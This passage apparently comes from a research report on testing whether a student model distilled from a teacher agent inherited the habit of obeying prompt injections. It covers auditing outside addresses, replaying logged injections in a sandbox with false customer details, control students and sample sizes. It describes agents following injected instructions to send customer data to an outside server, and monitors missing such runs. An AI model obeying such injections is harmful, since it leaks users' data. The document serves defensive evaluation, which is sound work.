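The auditor in this experiment looked for suspicious behaviour in general. The researchers think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably find the calls to the server. A list of every outside address the agent contacted could therefore be more useful than a general judgement about whether each run looks safe. Reviewers could start with any address that first appears halfway through training.

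### Replaying captured injections

The most direct test of the finished student is to show it the injections that monitoring caught. The developer rebuilds the page or tool output from the log, replaces the customer's details with false ones, blocks the network and records whether the student tries to send the data. No one appears to have published results from this test on students trained in a real pipeline, but it requires only the logs and a sandbox.

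The developer also needs a control student, trained on the same data without the runs in which the teacher obeyed an injection. Fine-tuning on clean data can itself change how often an agent follows injections, so comparing the student only with the untrained model wouldn't isolate the effect of those runs. In *ToolHazard*, clean fine-tuning made the smaller agent more likely to follow injections in the simulated environments and the larger one less likely.

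With 200 replays per model, a developer could reliably distinguish an attack success rate of 30% from one of 17%. They would need about 1,000 per model to distinguish 22% from 17%. Results also vary between training runs. There were four outbreaks in the ten runs with perfect labels, for example, so it would be better to train more than one student and more than one control. The extra training runs are affordable for a small model but expensive for a large one.

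Replaying the same pages with a different injection, and with none, would show what cue the student learned.

The test covers only injections that someone has found. It may also understate the damage if monitoring missed some injected runs, because those runs will be in the control's training data too and both models may have learned the same habit. If the student does worse than the control, the safest repair is to discard the affected runs and train again from weights that predate them.
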